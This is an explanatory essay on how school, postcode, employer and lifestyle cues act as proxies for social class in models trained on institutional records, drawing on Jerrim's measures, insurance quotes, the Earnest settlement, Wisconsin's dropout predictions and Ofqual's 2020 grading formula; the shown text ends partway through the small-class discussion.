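# Proxies for social class in models trained on institutional records

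## What is a proxy for social class?

A proxy for social class is a variable that carries information about a person's class when class itself is missing, hidden or forbidden. Institutional records, the data that schools, lenders, employers and public agencies keep in the course of their work, contain many such variables, including where people studied, where they live and who employs them. Organisations fit statistical models to these records to help decide whom to admit, hire or lend to. Although the records seldom include class, a model can end up sorting people by class through these proxies.

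A hypothetical applicant for a graduate job at a bank has a file that lists a fee-paying school in Surrey, a postcode in an expensive part of London and a last job at a private art gallery, but has no field for class. Most British readers would guess that her parents had money, and they would probably be right, but each clue could mislead them. She may have attended the school on a bursary, she may rent a box room in that postcode, and she may have worked at the gallery as a cleaner.

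*Beyond Outcome Gaps* (2026), a study of decision systems built from several language models, uses CVs written to signal class through hobbies and the prestige of a university or city. The hobbies of a high-status British applicant include polo and Alpine skiing, while those of a low-status applicant include darts and reality television. These lists rely on stereotypes, but a reader who shares the stereotypes will still infer the applicant's class.

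### Class, and why the field is empty

Social class, or social rank, is a person's position in a hierarchy of income, wealth, education, occupation and esteem, including the position inherited from parents. Socioeconomic status (SES) is a measured index of class that researchers usually build from income, education and occupation, so it covers less than class itself. *Impoverished Language Technology* (Cercas Curry, Talat and Hovy, 2024) describes the Great British Class Survey, which asked more than 160,000 people about their savings and housing, the social standing of people they knew and how they spent their leisure. Its designers sorted the answers into seven classes, from an elite down to a "precariat". Other schemes use three. Researchers also measure subjective class by asking people to place themselves on a ladder, and the results can disagree with all the objective measures.

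Institutions seldom record any of this, partly because collecting it is a nuisance. Cercas Curry and colleagues observe that gender and race each take a single data point, while a decent measure of SES needs at least four questions, some about money and most of them intrusive. The UK Government Statistical Service's *Socio-economic background harmonised standard* (2023) recommends eight questions, on topics such as free school meals and the job of the household's main earner when the respondent was about 14. *Explore our new guidance on data*, from the Social Mobility Commission, a British public advisory body, reports that employers complained of poor response rates, privacy worries and not knowing what to do with the answers.

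British employers also have no legal duty to report data on class. Large employers have had to report gender pay gaps since 2017, and the Cabinet Office's *Final stage impact assessment mandatory ethnicity and disability pay gap reporting* (2026) sets out a plan to add ethnicity and disability, but neither scheme covers class. The Social Mobility Foundation, a charity, told MPs that few employers would report class data without a legal duty, in a letter summarised in Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from the Social Mobility Foundation, re data collection* (2026). The letter cites one exception, the Civil Service, which tracks the parental occupation of recruits to its Fast Stream, a graduate scheme. *Where to start with collecting social mobility data in financial services firms*, an undated post from the law firm Allen & Overy, puts the share of firms that do not collect such data at 80%,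 which is a rough guide at best.

### Features, labels and three things called a proxy

An organisation builds a predictive model from past cases. A bank, for example, has a list of features *xᵢ* for each past employee *i*, which are the inputs (school, postcode, grades, previous employer), and a label *yᵢ*, the recorded outcome it wants to predict, such as promotion within three years. A learning algorithm searches for a function *m*, called the model, whose outputs *m(xᵢ)* match the labels as closely as possible. Given a new applicant's features *X*, the model returns a prediction *Ŷ = m(X)*.

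Suppose 300 of 1,000 past employees went to fee-paying schools, and 150 of them were promoted, compared with 210 of the other 700. A model whose only feature is school type will predict a 50% chance of promotion for applicants from fee-paying schools and 30% for everyone else, even though it has no class variable. If grades and other features are added, the weight on school type will shrink or grow depending on how much of the gap they account for.

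People use "proxy" to mean at least three things in this setting, and arguments about class go wrong when people switch between those meanings.

A proxy stands in for a quantity that a researcher wants but cannot get. An area's deprivation score, for example, stands in for the poverty of the people who live there. In the 1960s the linguist William Labov studied class and accent in New York by asking department-store clerks for directions to goods on the fourth floor and counting dropped *r*s. He used the status of the store as a proxy for the status of the clerk. Cercas Curry and colleagues found only about 20 papers on language technology that dealt with socioeconomic status. Most of those used one or two components such as income or education, and one used restaurant prices. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) describes how fairness auditors use proxies when they lack demographic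 data. They infer the missing trait from features that correlate with it, then check whether a model treats the inferred groups differently.

In research on discrimination, a proxy is an input that carries information about a sensitive attribute, the trait whose influence on the decision is in question. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) gives the standard example. A bank's system, trained on twenty years of loans, associates one postcode with frequent defaults. If the postcode also tracks racial origin, refusing loans there harms people of that origin, even though nobody recorded their origin. Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, distinguishes simple proxies, where one feature reveals the group, from complex ones, where several features reveal it only together. Sharma also reports that lenders often manage proxies by keeping green,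 yellow and red lists of variables. Sharma works for the lending company Upstart, which funded the research.

The label, meaning the outcome a model is trained to predict, can also be a proxy. A parole board wants to know who will reoffend, but its data show only who was reconvicted. Similarly, the bank wants to predict ability but has records only of promotions. If its managers promoted people who sounded like themselves, a model that predicts promotion perfectly will reproduce that preference. Removing every suspicious input would not fix this, because the model would still be trained to predict promotion.

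One column of data can have more than one of these roles. An auditor may use postcode to estimate which borrowers are poor and check whether the lender treats them fairly, while the lender's own model uses the same postcode to set their interest rate. A strong link between postcode and poverty makes the auditor's estimate more accurate, but it is a problem for borrowers because their interest rate can then depend indirectly on whether they are poor.

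### Dependence, cause or intention

Even for inputs alone, there is no settled definition of a proxy. Tschantz (2022), in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, collected the definitions in earlier work and put them into a common framework. Its two basic elements are capacity, meaning how accurately the suspected proxy *P* can recreate the sensitive attribute *A*, and use, meaning whether *P* helps to produce the prediction *Ŷ*. An input can have one without the other. A photograph of a face reveals skin colour well enough, as Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues (2024) point out in *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination*, but a system working from photographs does not necessarily exploit that to anyone's disadvantage. Tschantz adds further elements, such as whether the predictions end up differing by *A* and whether *P* is used *because* it tracks *A*. The definitions differ mainly in the kind of link they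 require, which may be statistical dependence, causal effect or intention.

The loosest definition is dependence, which makes *P* a proxy for *A* if the two correlate. But nearly everything correlates a little with race or class, and some strong correlates seem innocent. The result of a test for the sickle-cell gene correlates with race, but a doctor who uses it to predict sickle-cell anaemia is plainly interested in the gene. The correlation also depends on the population. Tschantz imagines one that is absent in the world as a whole, strong in the United States, absent in Georgia and strong in Atlanta, and asks how an auditor of a hiring tool should interpret it.

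Causal definitions ask what brings about what. Kilbertus and colleagues, whose account Tschantz examines, require a proxy to descend from *A* in a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows show which variables directly influence which others. For proxy discrimination they also require that changing *P* changes the predictions:

Pr[*Ŷ* = *ŷ* | do(*P* = *p*)] ≠ Pr[*Ŷ* = *ŷ* | do(*P* = *p′*)]

for some output *ŷ* and some pair of values *p* and *p′*. Here do(*P* = *p*) denotes an intervention: setting *P* to *p* by hand, in contrast to picking out people who already have that value. Former pupils of fee-paying schools differ from other people in a hundred ways, and picking them out brings all those differences along. Setting the school by hand changes only the school and whatever the school goes on to affect.

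Tschantz doubts that a proxy has to be an effect of its target. An employer that wants to avoid staff with high medical costs might ask whether applicants are willing to gather shopping carts. Good health leads to both willingness and low medical costs, but neither of these causes the other. The employer could still use willingness to screen out applicants likely to have high costs, and most people would call it a proxy.

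In *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, the legal scholars Prince and Schwarcz (2020) propose a different causal idea, based on why *P* is useful. For example, membership of a support group for people with a genetic disease predicts insurance claims because it tracks the gene, so it should stop predicting them once a model controls for the gene. *P* can be a proxy in this sense without anyone having planned it.

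Under US constitutional law, a trait counts as a proxy only if someone chose it for its effect on a group. Hellman (2025), in *Why The Proxy Problem Is So Hard*, traces this rule to a 1979 case about a lifetime hiring preference for veterans in Massachusetts, when nearly 98% of veterans were men. The Supreme Court held that the preference was not sex discrimination unless the legislature had adopted it because of its effect on women. Hellman notes that this definition leaves almost no proxies in machine learning, since algorithms select variables for accuracy rather than for their effect on a group.

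We can apply these definitions to the applicant's school. The bank's model uses school type as a feature, though nobody at the bank was thinking about class.

If a proxy is any feature that is statistically dependent on class, the school is a proxy, because fee-paying schools draw more heavily on rich families than on poor ones. The postcode and the gallery are also proxies, and the hobbies quite possibly are. But if everyone in the applicant pool went to a fee-paying school, school type carries no information about class within that pool, so it is not a proxy there.

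Whether a person's school counts as a proxy under the causal definition, which requires a proxy to be an effect of class, depends on which class is meant. School qualifies as a proxy for the class she was born into, because her parents' money paid the fees. It does not qualify for the class she occupies now, because the influence runs mostly from school to career. Whether a model discriminates through school is a separate question, and it can do so even when it gives school no direct weight. Weerts and colleagues give the example of a hiring model in which degree subject barely counts but leads to years of programming experience, which count a great deal. A school that raises exam grades would have the same effect in a model that relies on those grades.

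On Prince and Schwarcz's account, whether such a school is a proxy for class depends on why its former pupils win promotion. If managers favour a certain accent, the school is a proxy because it predicts promotion by tracking class. If the school taught better mathematics and the job needs mathematics, some of its predictive value would remain with class held fixed. Hellman reads the account as requiring that *all* of the predictive value come from the link with class, in which case the school would not be a proxy. Prince and Schwarcz's wording, which Tschantz quotes, is "at least in part", and under that wording the school probably would still be a proxy.

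If a proxy is defined by intention, a school filter is a proxy for social class only when someone, such as a recruiter, adds it to keep out working-class applicants. The data and the model's output might be identical without that intention.

Tschantz does not choose a single definition and concludes that the charge of proxy discrimination becomes more apt as more of the elements hold, and hold more strongly. That seems right as a description of how people use the term, but it is not much help to someone deciding whether to approve a model. In models fitted to records, nearly every input would count as a proxy if dependence were enough, and almost none would if intention were required. Most of the useful disagreement is therefore about causes and explanations, where class is hardest to handle.

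### Why class is harder than sex or race

Most work on proxies concerns sex or race, and its methods assume that each person either belongs to a group or doesn't. Sharma's test, for instance, looks for values of a feature at which an unusually high share of people belong to the group. Class comes in degrees, so someone has to choose a cutoff before running the test, and the result will depend on that choice. *Understanding a workforce's socio economic background for change* (2021), a guide for employers, treats school type as a marker of extreme advantage and free school meals as a marker of extreme disadvantage. Attendance at a fee-paying school might identify people at the top of the scale very well but barely distinguish the middle from the bottom.

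Class also has several parts, which can rank the same people differently. Alun Francis, who chairs the Social Mobility Commission, told MPs in the Women and Equalities Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025) that sociologists tend to measure mobility by occupation and economists by income. A plumber has a manual job but may earn more than a primary-school teacher, who has a professional one. A postcode that tracks income would then rank the plumber higher, while a university degree would rank the teacher higher. Neither measure is wrong, but calling each one "a proxy for class" hides which part of class it tracks.

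A person's class can also change. Sex and race can raise similar questions, but changing class over a lifetime is ordinary. Francis reported that 76% of respondents in the Commission's research called themselves working class despite having better-paid, higher-status jobs than their parents. Records of someone's childhood school and current employer are evidence of their class at different times, and as the applicant's case showed, the choice of time can reverse the direction of causation.

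The last difficulty is that the school may be part of her class as well as evidence of it. Hellman raises the general problem by asking whether an employer who refuses to hire wheelchair users is using a proxy for disability or an aspect of it. The philosopher Lily Hu, whose work Hellman discusses, argues that some of the correlations an algorithm finds with being Black are part of what it is, socially, to be Black. The same could be true of schooling and class. The Government Statistical Service includes type of secondary school among its eight questions on background. That doesn't prove schooling is part of class, since a survey question can be a mere indicator. But if an auditor scores people on an index that includes schooling, schooling will predict the score partly because it is in the index. And if having gone to such a school is part of being upper class, then a model with school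 among its inputs uses class itself, and a policy of leaving class out has not kept it out.

Hellman thinks the distinction between a proxy and a part need not matter much in practice, because the law could treat a decision based on either as a decision based on the protected trait. This works for disability but helps less with class, which many discrimination laws do not protect.

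## How much do a school, a postcode and an employer reveal about class?

To test a proxy, researchers need people for whom they know both the proxy and some measure of class. Some of the best evidence comes from England, where many universities accept disadvantaged applicants with lower entry grades. They seldom know what an applicant's parents earn, so they judge disadvantage mostly by postcode.

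In *Measuring Disadvantage*, Jerrim (2021) tested how well postcodes and other proxy measures track family income. He used a survey of 7,439 children in England whose parents had reported their income six times between the child's infancy and age 14. He counted the bottom fifth of families by long-run income as poor and compared each measure with that classification. In the table, a correlation of 1 would mean that a measure tracks income perfectly, and 0 that the two have no straight-line relationship. The last two columns give the share of poor children each measure misses and the share of other children it wrongly counts as poor, at the cutoff that keeps these errors lowest.

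| Measure | Correlation with family income | Correlation with poverty | Poor children missed | Other children counted as poor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family income in a single year | 0.81 | 0.73 | 14% | 21% |
| Free school meals (share of school years eligible) | 0.44 | 0.68 | 26% | 20% |
| Acorn (commercial classification of postcodes) | 0.54 | 0.56 | 24% | 31% |
| Index of Multiple Deprivation (official area score) | 0.48 | 0.47 | 27% | 30% |
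| POLAR (university participation by area) | 0.38 | 0.22 | 39% | 48% |
| TUNDRA (the same, for state-school pupils) | 0.30 | 0.17 | 52% | 42% |

Even a family's actual income in one year misses 14% of the children who are poor over the long run, which is a useful benchmark for judging school, postcode and employer as proxies.

Free school meal status identifies poverty nearly as well as a single year's income does, because only families with very low incomes qualify. It is much worse at ranking everyone else, since about 70% of the children never qualified and their records don't distinguish a nurse's child from a banker's. Postcodes, by contrast, are better at identifying high income than poverty. Acorn's correlation is 0.66 with high income and 0.56 with poverty, while POLAR's correlations are 0.47 and 0.22.

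Acorn probably performs better than the other area measures because it groups about 15 households at a time. The Index of Multiple Deprivation averages over roughly 650 households, and POLAR over about 7,500 people. POLAR also measures how many young people go to university, which is only loosely related to their parents' earnings.

The errors are also systematic. Jerrim found that among families with the same deprivation score, those who rent, live in London, have a single parent or belong to an ethnic minority are more likely to be poor than the score suggests. Anyone who treats the score as a measure of class will underestimate poverty in those groups.

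### Poor areas and poor people

The ecological fallacy is inferring a person's circumstances from the average for a group or area. *Who counts as socioeconomically disadvantaged for the purposes of widening access* (2022) shows how large the errors can be, using records for 1.14 million English pupils. About 23% had received free school meals at some point in the previous six years. The most deprived fifth of areas contained only 45% of those pupils, and about half of the pupils living there had never had free meals.

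Of 1,000 pupils spread out in the same way, about 232 have had free school meals. About 104 of them live in the most deprived areas, alongside about 104 pupils who have never had free meals. The other 128 live elsewhere. A university that treated everyone from the deprived areas as poor would be wrong about half of them, and it would miss more poor pupils than it found. If it included the most deprived two-fifths of areas, it would find about 162 of the 232, but 60% of the pupils it treated as poor would never have had free meals.

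Some poor pupils do not receive free school meals because their families never claimed them or earned slightly too much to qualify. According to its official documentation, the deprivation index is "not a suitable tool for targeting individuals".

An organisation might still want the postcode, because in this example the chance that a pupil has had free meals is about 50% inside the deprived areas and 16% outside them. A lender with 100,000 customers could use a gap like that to predict quite well how many people in each group were poor, but not which ones.

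Published error rates for the same measure can look very different because researchers divide by different totals. In the pupil records, 57% of the pupils Acorn flags, meaning those in its two poorest categories, had never had free meals. Jerrim's false positive rate for Acorn, 31%, is a share of the children who aren't poor. In a group of 1,000 children of whom 200 are poor, Jerrim's rates mean that Acorn flags 152 of the poor children and 248 of the others, so 62% of the flagged children are not poor, which is roughly in line with the 57% in the pupil records.

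Jerrim's rates can't be shares of the flagged children, though he sometimes describes them that way. POLAR flags 54% of children at his cutoff. If only 48% of those were wrongly flagged, at least 28% of all children would be poor, but he defined the poor as 20%.

### Schools and universities

Attendance at a state school reveals almost nothing about poverty. In the pupil records, 75% of state-school pupils had never had free school meals, compared with 77% of all pupils. Knowing which state school someone attended reveals more, though the errors are similar to those for postcodes. The fifth of schools with the most pupils on free meals contained only about 40% of the pupils who had ever had them, and around half of the pupils in those schools had never had them.

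Fee-paying schools are rarer and more informative. Jerrim reproduces figures from Henderson, Shure and Adamecz-Völgyi on English graduates, about two-thirds of whom were the first in their family to get a degree. Of the graduates with a graduate parent, 14% had attended a fee-paying school, compared with 4% of the first-generation graduates. In a group of 300 graduates, about 14 would be privately educated with a graduate parent and 8 would be privately educated without one. Privately educated graduates are therefore about twice as likely as state-educated ones to have a graduate parent (64% compared with 31%), but assuming that all of them do would be wrong about a third of the time. Attending a fee-paying school may well be better evidence of parents' money than of their education, but these figures don't test that.

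A university's name carries some of the same information. More than 30% of Oxford's 2019 intake came from fee-paying schools, which educate 7% of pupils. Even so, a guess that an Oxford student went to a fee-paying school would usually be wrong.

### Jobs, employers and car insurance

A person's occupation reveals a good deal about their current class, since occupation is part of what class means. It is weaker evidence of the class they were born into. The TUC, the British trade union federation, analysed the earnings of people who graduated in 2016/17. Six months after graduating, 18% of the privately educated graduates in work earned more than £30,000, compared with 9% of the state-educated. Graduates whose parents had professional jobs were also twice as likely to earn that much as those whose parents had routine ones.

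Privately educated graduates can be twice as likely as state-educated ones to earn a high salary and still be a minority of high earners. Suppose 100 of 1,000 employed graduates went to fee-paying schools and 900 to state schools. At the TUC's rates, 18 of the 100 and 81 of the 900 would earn over £30,000, so more than four-fifths of the high earners would be state-educated. An employer's name could reveal more about class than a salary does if the firm recruits from a narrow background, but most British firms don't record the class background of their staff.

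In the United States, car insurers have used education and occupation to set prices, although states generally bar them from using income. Consumer Reports (2021) requested 869 online quotes from nine insurers in 21 ZIP codes across six states and Washington, D.C. The customer was always a fictional 30-year-old woman with a 2016 Toyota Camry and a clean driving record, and only her education and job changed.

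Three insurers quoted higher average prices to customers with less education, and two of them, Geico and Progressive, also charged service workers more than managers. *Why Your Education and Job Could Mean You're Paying Too Much* (Waddell, 2021) reports that Geico's average quote was $815 for customers without a high school diploma and $700 for those with an advanced degree. By occupation, it was $814 for a cashier and $718 for an executive. In Hoboken, New Jersey, a cashier without a diploma was quoted $455 more than an executive with a graduate degree. The other six insurers showed no sign of using education or occupation in the ZIP codes tested.

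These gaps show how much a few companies' prices depend on education and job, not how closely education and job track income. Eric Poe, an executive at an insurer that uses neither, called them "income proxies" and doubted that any two criteria were more closely correlated with income. The industry says education and job predict the cost of claims, and a handful of state regulators who analysed industry data agreed. Waddell points out that insurers don't share the data with independent researchers, so outsiders can't check how strong the link is or what causes it. On Prince and Schwarcz's account of proxies, the cause is what matters. If education predicts claims only because it tracks income, the insurers are in effect basing prices on income.

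Several such factors can add up. The Consumer Federation of America (2016) compared quotes for hypothetical good drivers in different economic circumstances. According to Adriano's *This underwriting factor can cause clients to pay 59% more*, premiums for the lower-income drivers were 59% higher on average, a difference of $681. The gap between the top and bottom of Geico's education scale was much smaller, at 16%, but the two tests covered different companies and places, so the number of factors may not explain all of the difference.

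Some legislators now restrict these factors as a group. New York's new budget bars car insurers from basing rates on education, occupation, homeownership or ZIP code, according to Insurance Journal's *NY Lawmakers Agree to Governor’s Auto Insurance Reforms* (2026). The state had already curbed the use of education and occupation. A New Jersey bill introduced in January would ban the use of education, occupation and credit score, according to LegiPlex's *New Jersey Senate Bill S2248* (2026).

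### Polo, sailing and country music

Employers also see class cues that no official index includes. Rivera and Tilcsik, in *Class Advantage, Commitment Penalty*, sent applications from fictitious law students to 316 offices of large American law firms in fourteen cities. The students attended selective but non-elite law schools. The researchers randomly assigned each application a gender and a set of class cues and kept everything else identical.

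ABA Journal's *Like polo and sailing?* lists the cues to applicants' class. The higher-class applicants sailed for their college, played polo and liked classical music, while the lower-class applicants ran track, played pick-up soccer and liked country music. Both groups had won an athletic award, but the lower-class applicants' award was for athletes on financial aid. Both had also been mentors, the higher-class applicants to first-year law students and the lower-class applicants to students who were the first in their family to attend college.

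The offices issued 22 interview invitations:

| Applicant | Invitations | Approximate rate, if groups were equal in size |
|---|---|---|
| Higher-class man | 13 | 16% |
| Higher-class woman | 3 | 4% |
| Lower-class man | 1 | 1% |
| Lower-class woman | 5 | 6% |

The higher-class men did significantly better than each of the other groups, so the class cues seem to have mattered a great deal for men, at least in this part of the job market. The two groups of women differed by only two invitations, which is too few to support a claim that higher-class cues hurt women.

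The audit measures how readers responded to the cues. It can't measure how accurate the cues are, because the applicants were fictitious and had no real class background. It also can't separate the effect of polo from that of the financial-aid award, because each application included a whole set of cues.

### Many weak clues

The best evidence on the accuracy of lifestyle cues comes from *Coming apart?* (2020), in which Bertrand and Kamenica tested how well a computer could guess Americans' income group from their habits. They sampled equal numbers of people from the top and bottom quarters of household income, relative to similar kinds of household. They trained a combination of three machine-learning methods on 70% of the sample and counted its correct guesses on the rest, where random guessing would be right half the time.

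For a single yes-or-no item, the accuracy of the best guess depends on how much more common the item is in one group than the other:

accuracy = ½ + ½ |*r* − *p*|

where *r* is the share of rich people with the item and *p* the share of poor people. In 2016, owning an iPhone identified the income group correctly 69.8% of the time, which implies a gap in ownership of about 40 percentage points. No other brand in any year did as well. Having seen the film *Gone Girl* gave 54.3%, barely better than tossing a coin. Most of the films, television programmes and magazines that Bertrand and Kamenica list as the *most* informative are between 52% and 62%.

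Guesses were much more accurate when they combined many clues of the same kinds. They were right about 80% of the time with about a thousand answers on films, television and magazines, and 85% to 89% of the time with several thousand answers about purchases and possessions. Those rates would be lower in the whole population, because the study left out the middle half of the income distribution, where people are hardest to tell apart.

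If each clue is right 60% of the time and the clues err independently, a majority vote of 25 clues is right about 85% of the time. Real clues overlap, since someone with heated car seats probably also has Bluetooth in the car, so even thousands of them fall short of certainty.

Combining proxies can add almost nothing when they overlap. Jerrim (2020), in *Measuring socio-economic background using administrative data*, tested an index from the Institute for Fiscal Studies, a British research institute, that combines free school meals, the deprivation index, Acorn and neighbourhood census data. The index had a correlation of 0.55 with family income, against 0.54 for Acorn alone. Most of its components measure the same neighbourhood. Jerrim still found a combined index useful for estimating differences between income groups, where errors about individuals can cancel out.

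That result probably understates what a trained model could do with the same data. The index weights its ingredients by how they vary together, without reference to income. Its correlation with poverty is 0.51, lower than the 0.68 for free school meals alone, so the weighting must have lost some information. A model trained to predict something related to income could learn its own weights, using free meals to separate the poor from everyone else and Acorn to identify the rich.

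The useful clues also change over time, though the overall accuracy of predicting income from them hardly does. In 1992, owning a telephone answering machine or using Grey Poupon mustard was among the better signs of a high income, and by 2016 owning an iPhone had replaced them. A school, a postcode or an employer is likewise weak evidence of any one person's class, but several clues that carry different information can together identify class quite accurately, and deleting one may reduce that accuracy very little.

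## How does a model trained on past records learn to reward rank?

A learning algorithm puts weight on features that help it match the labels in its training data. If people of high rank tend to have more favorable labels, it will put weight on features that correlate with rank.

People of high rank can have better labels because the labels are decisions by staff who favoured them, or because there are no labels for the people those staff turned away. The labels may also be accurate records of what happened to people who had unequal chances. Whatever the labels are, a model can also treat each person as an average member of their school or neighbourhood. The remedy depends on which of these is happening. A better label, for example, can stop a model from copying old decisions, but it does nothing about unequal chances.

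### Copying old decisions

Suppose a lender has records of 1,000 past applicants with similar finances, 100 of whom worked for prestigious firms. Its staff offered a low interest rate to 60 of those 100 and to 270 of the other 900, and 95% of each group repaid. Knowing an applicant's employer would not help a model predict repayment, but it would be very useful to a model trained to predict what the staff offered. That second model would rate applicants from prestigious firms as twice as likely to be offered the low rate (60% compared with 30%).

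Massachusetts accused the student-loan company Earnest of something close to this. In a July 2025 settlement, the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, Earnest agreed to pay the state $2.5 million and change how it assesses applicants. Earnest denies the allegations, and the settlement is not an admission.

Earnest's first model for refinancing student loans was a scorecard. People chose its variables and weights based on what they thought would predict default. Until September 2017, it included the "cohort default rate", a US government figure for the average rate of loan defaults at each college. Applicants could therefore lose points because other people from their college had failed to repay. The Attorney General's Office alleges that this penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than White ones. *Disparate Impact Lives* (Gray, Hall and colleagues,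 2025) notes that lenders had mostly adjusted their practices after earlier disputes over such rates.

Until 2018, Earnest's underwriters, who assess applications, could also overrule the model. They worked partly on the theory that certain careers, degrees and jobs predict a high income, so they could give a discount to someone at a top law firm even if the model's score implied a higher rate. They had a five-page list of factors to consider but no written policy on how to balance them, and Earnest had no practice for recording exceptions. According to the office, some applicants in similar financial circumstances got different results.

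In 2019 Earnest also began to offer new student loans. The office alleges that Earnest designed the model for these loans, "in part or in whole", to replicate its earlier refinancing decisions. If so, a job at a top law firm could count in an applicant's favour because past underwriters favoured it, whether or not it predicted repayment. Rivera and Tilcsik's audit suggested that such firms may have their own class preferences, and a lender that learned to favour their employees would inherit some of those preferences.

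The case is limited evidence about class, because the allegations concern race and immigration status and no court tested them. The settlement text also doesn't give the later model's weights, so it is unclear how much a prestigious employer helped. But the settlement does treat college prestige as a problem in its own right, since Earnest may no longer use either the cohort default rate or a college's rank as an input.

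### People with no outcome

The obvious remedy is to train on repayment instead of on staff decisions. But a lender sees repayment only from the people it lent to. The model therefore estimates

Pr(repaid | *x*, accepted)

when the lender needs Pr(repaid | *x*), the chance that anyone with features *x* would repay. The two differ if the staff relied on something relevant that the records leave out.

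A lender doesn't learn whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, and these missing outcomes can push a model's predictions in either direction. Suppose 100 people from a low-ranking college applied, and the lender accepted only the ten who impressed its staff in an interview. If nine of them repaid, the model will estimate the college's repayment rate at 90%, which may be far too high for the other 90 applicants. If the lender accepted nobody from the college, the model has to extrapolate from other borrowers, and a mistaken prediction that the college's students won't repay could last for years because the lender never makes a loan that would disprove it. Some model builders might fill the gap by counting every refused applicant as a defaulter, but this trains the model to reproduce the lender's old decisions.

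Earnest had a rule that would create such a gap. Until June 2023, it automatically refused applicants who lacked at least a green card, the US permit for permanent residents, before they submitted a full application and without assessing whether they could repay. Because it made no loans to these applicants, it could not learn from their repayments. The Attorney General's Office objected to the rule as a risk of discrimination by national origin and did not claim that the missing records had distorted a model, so the case shows only how the gap arises. The settlement also forbids any model that would replicate the rule. This is a sensible precaution, because a model trained on the old refusals could keep making them after Earnest deleted the rule.

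### Accurate records of unequal chances

Schools can often see the outcome for nearly every pupil. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), Wisconsin ran a Dropout Early Warning System from 2012 to 2023 that gave teachers a risk score for each middle-school pupil. The system used more than 40 features, including family income, race, test scores and school size. Its label was whether earlier pupils had graduated from high school on time, which is a recorded outcome rather than a teacher's opinion.

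*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) checked the predictions for about 215,000 pupils. Nearly 97% of the pupils labelled low risk graduated on time, compared with 83% of those labelled moderate risk and fewer than 70% of those labelled high risk.

They then tested how much of this accuracy depended on information about individual pupils. They trained two new models on the same 160,000 or so pupils. One used all the features, and the other used only facts about the school and district, such as the school's average maths score and the district's median income, so it gave the same score to all pupils with the same school and district data. They tested both on about 40,000 other pupils and looked at the 11% each model rated least likely to graduate, because the state's system put about that share in its high-risk group.

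Each model picked out about 4,400 pupils. Of the full model's picks, 61% graduated on time and roughly 1,720 pupils did not. Of the school-and-district model's picks, 68% graduated on time and roughly 1,410 did not. About 90% of pupils statewide graduated on time, so picking 4,400 at random would have found about 440 who did not. School and district alone therefore supplied about three-quarters of the full model's improvement over chance.

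Perdomo and colleagues attribute this to segregation. Five of Wisconsin's roughly 500 high schools account for 10% of the state's dropouts, and more than 90% of the pupils at those five qualify for free or reduced-price lunch. Within a school, test scores, race and sex were only weakly related to graduation. They warn that the result might not hold in a place like New York City.

Perdomo and colleagues also argue that the individual scores added nothing useful for directing help. If support raises a pupil's chance of graduating by five percentage points, it should produce as many extra graduates in a group where 68% would have graduated anyway as in one where 61% would. That assumes the support works equally well for both groups, which is plausible but unproven. Moving a pupil from the moderate-risk to the high-risk label in Wisconsin seemed to raise the chance of graduating by about five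 points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from −2 to 12, so the labels may not have helped anyone. Perdomo and colleagues acknowledge that the school-based approach overlooks struggling pupils in good schools.

In Wisconsin, a prediction that a pupil would do badly was supposed to bring that pupil extra help. If a college or an employer used the same prediction to choose people, pupils from poor districts would lose out because of where they went to school, and the model would be just as accurate. Cleaning up the labels wouldn't prevent this, because the labels are correct.

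Even as a guide to who needed help, the scores favoured better-off pupils in one respect. They overestimated the risk for pupils in general, but less so for those who qualified for free or reduced-price lunch. A poorer pupil would therefore have come later in the queue for support than a better-off pupil with the same real risk.

### Giving pupils their school's average

England went further in 2020 and used schools' past results to set individual pupils' grades. The government had cancelled exams because of Covid-19, including A levels, which pupils take at about 18 and universities use to choose students. Ofqual, the exams regulator, asked teachers to estimate a grade for each pupil in each subject and to rank the pupils from best to worst. The estimates would have raised the share of A* grades, the highest, from 7.7% to 13.9% in one year. Ofqual therefore used a statistical model that,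 in most large classes, kept the teachers' rankings and ignored their estimated grades.

The model was a fixed formula, not a machine-learning system, but it did openly what a trained model can do when school is one of its features. Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) works through the example of an imaginary school with 35 pupils taking a subject. The calculation for grade B or above went as follows.

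1. Ofqual looked up the school's results in that subject for 2017 to 2019, when 42.7% of its pupils got a B or above.
2. It used national records to see how pupils with different results at GCSE, the exams taken at 16, usually do in the subject at A level. Among pupils in the top tenth at GCSE, 94.5% got a B or above, compared with 26.3% of those in the fifth tenth.
3. On those national figures, 38.3% of the school's past pupils should have got a B or above, and 43.7% of its 2020 pupils should. The 2020 group therefore looked 5.4 points stronger.
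4. Only 31 of the 35 pupils had usable GCSE records, so Ofqual counted 89% of the difference, or 4.8 points. Adding this to 42.7% gave 47.5%.
5. Since 47.5% of 35 is 16.6, the 17 pupils at the top of the teachers' ranking got a B or above.

In symbols,

*P* = *c* + *r*(*q* − *p*)

where *c* is the school's past share of pupils at the grade or above, *p* and *q* are the shares that national figures predict for its past and present pupils, and *r* is the share of pupils with usable records. Ofqual did this for every grade and then made a national adjustment that could move pupils close to a boundary.

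Before that adjustment, the imaginary school had three A*s, five As, nine Bs, eleven Cs, four Ds, two Es and one fail. Because a few past pupils had failed, the fail went to the pupil the teachers had ranked last, even if they expected that pupil to pass.

A pupil's own GCSE results affected how many good grades the class received, but not who received them. If a school had awarded no A*s in a subject for three years and its 2020 pupils were much like their predecessors, the formula would award no A*s, so even the best pupil the school had ever taught could get one only through the final adjustment.

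Ofqual knew that a school's past results carried information about its pupils' backgrounds. It wrote that using those results might be enough to account indirectly for the school's social make-up, which amounts to expecting past results to work as a proxy for social class.

### Why small classes were exempt, and who gained

A handful of past results says little about how the next handful of pupils will do, so Ofqual relied on teachers' grades for small classes. It measured size with an average that leans towards the smaller of two numbers:

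*n̄* = 1 / (0.5/*n*₂₀₂₀ + 0.5/*n*ₚₐₛₜ)

Here *n*₂₀₂₀ is the number of pupils taking the subject at the school in 2020, and *n*ₚₐₛₜ is the total over the earlier years. If *n̄* was below 5, pupils got the grades their teachers gave them. If it was above 15, the model set their grades. Between 5 and 15, Ofqual blended the two, weighting them equally at 10. A subject taken by ten pupils in each of the four years has an *n̄* of exactly 15.

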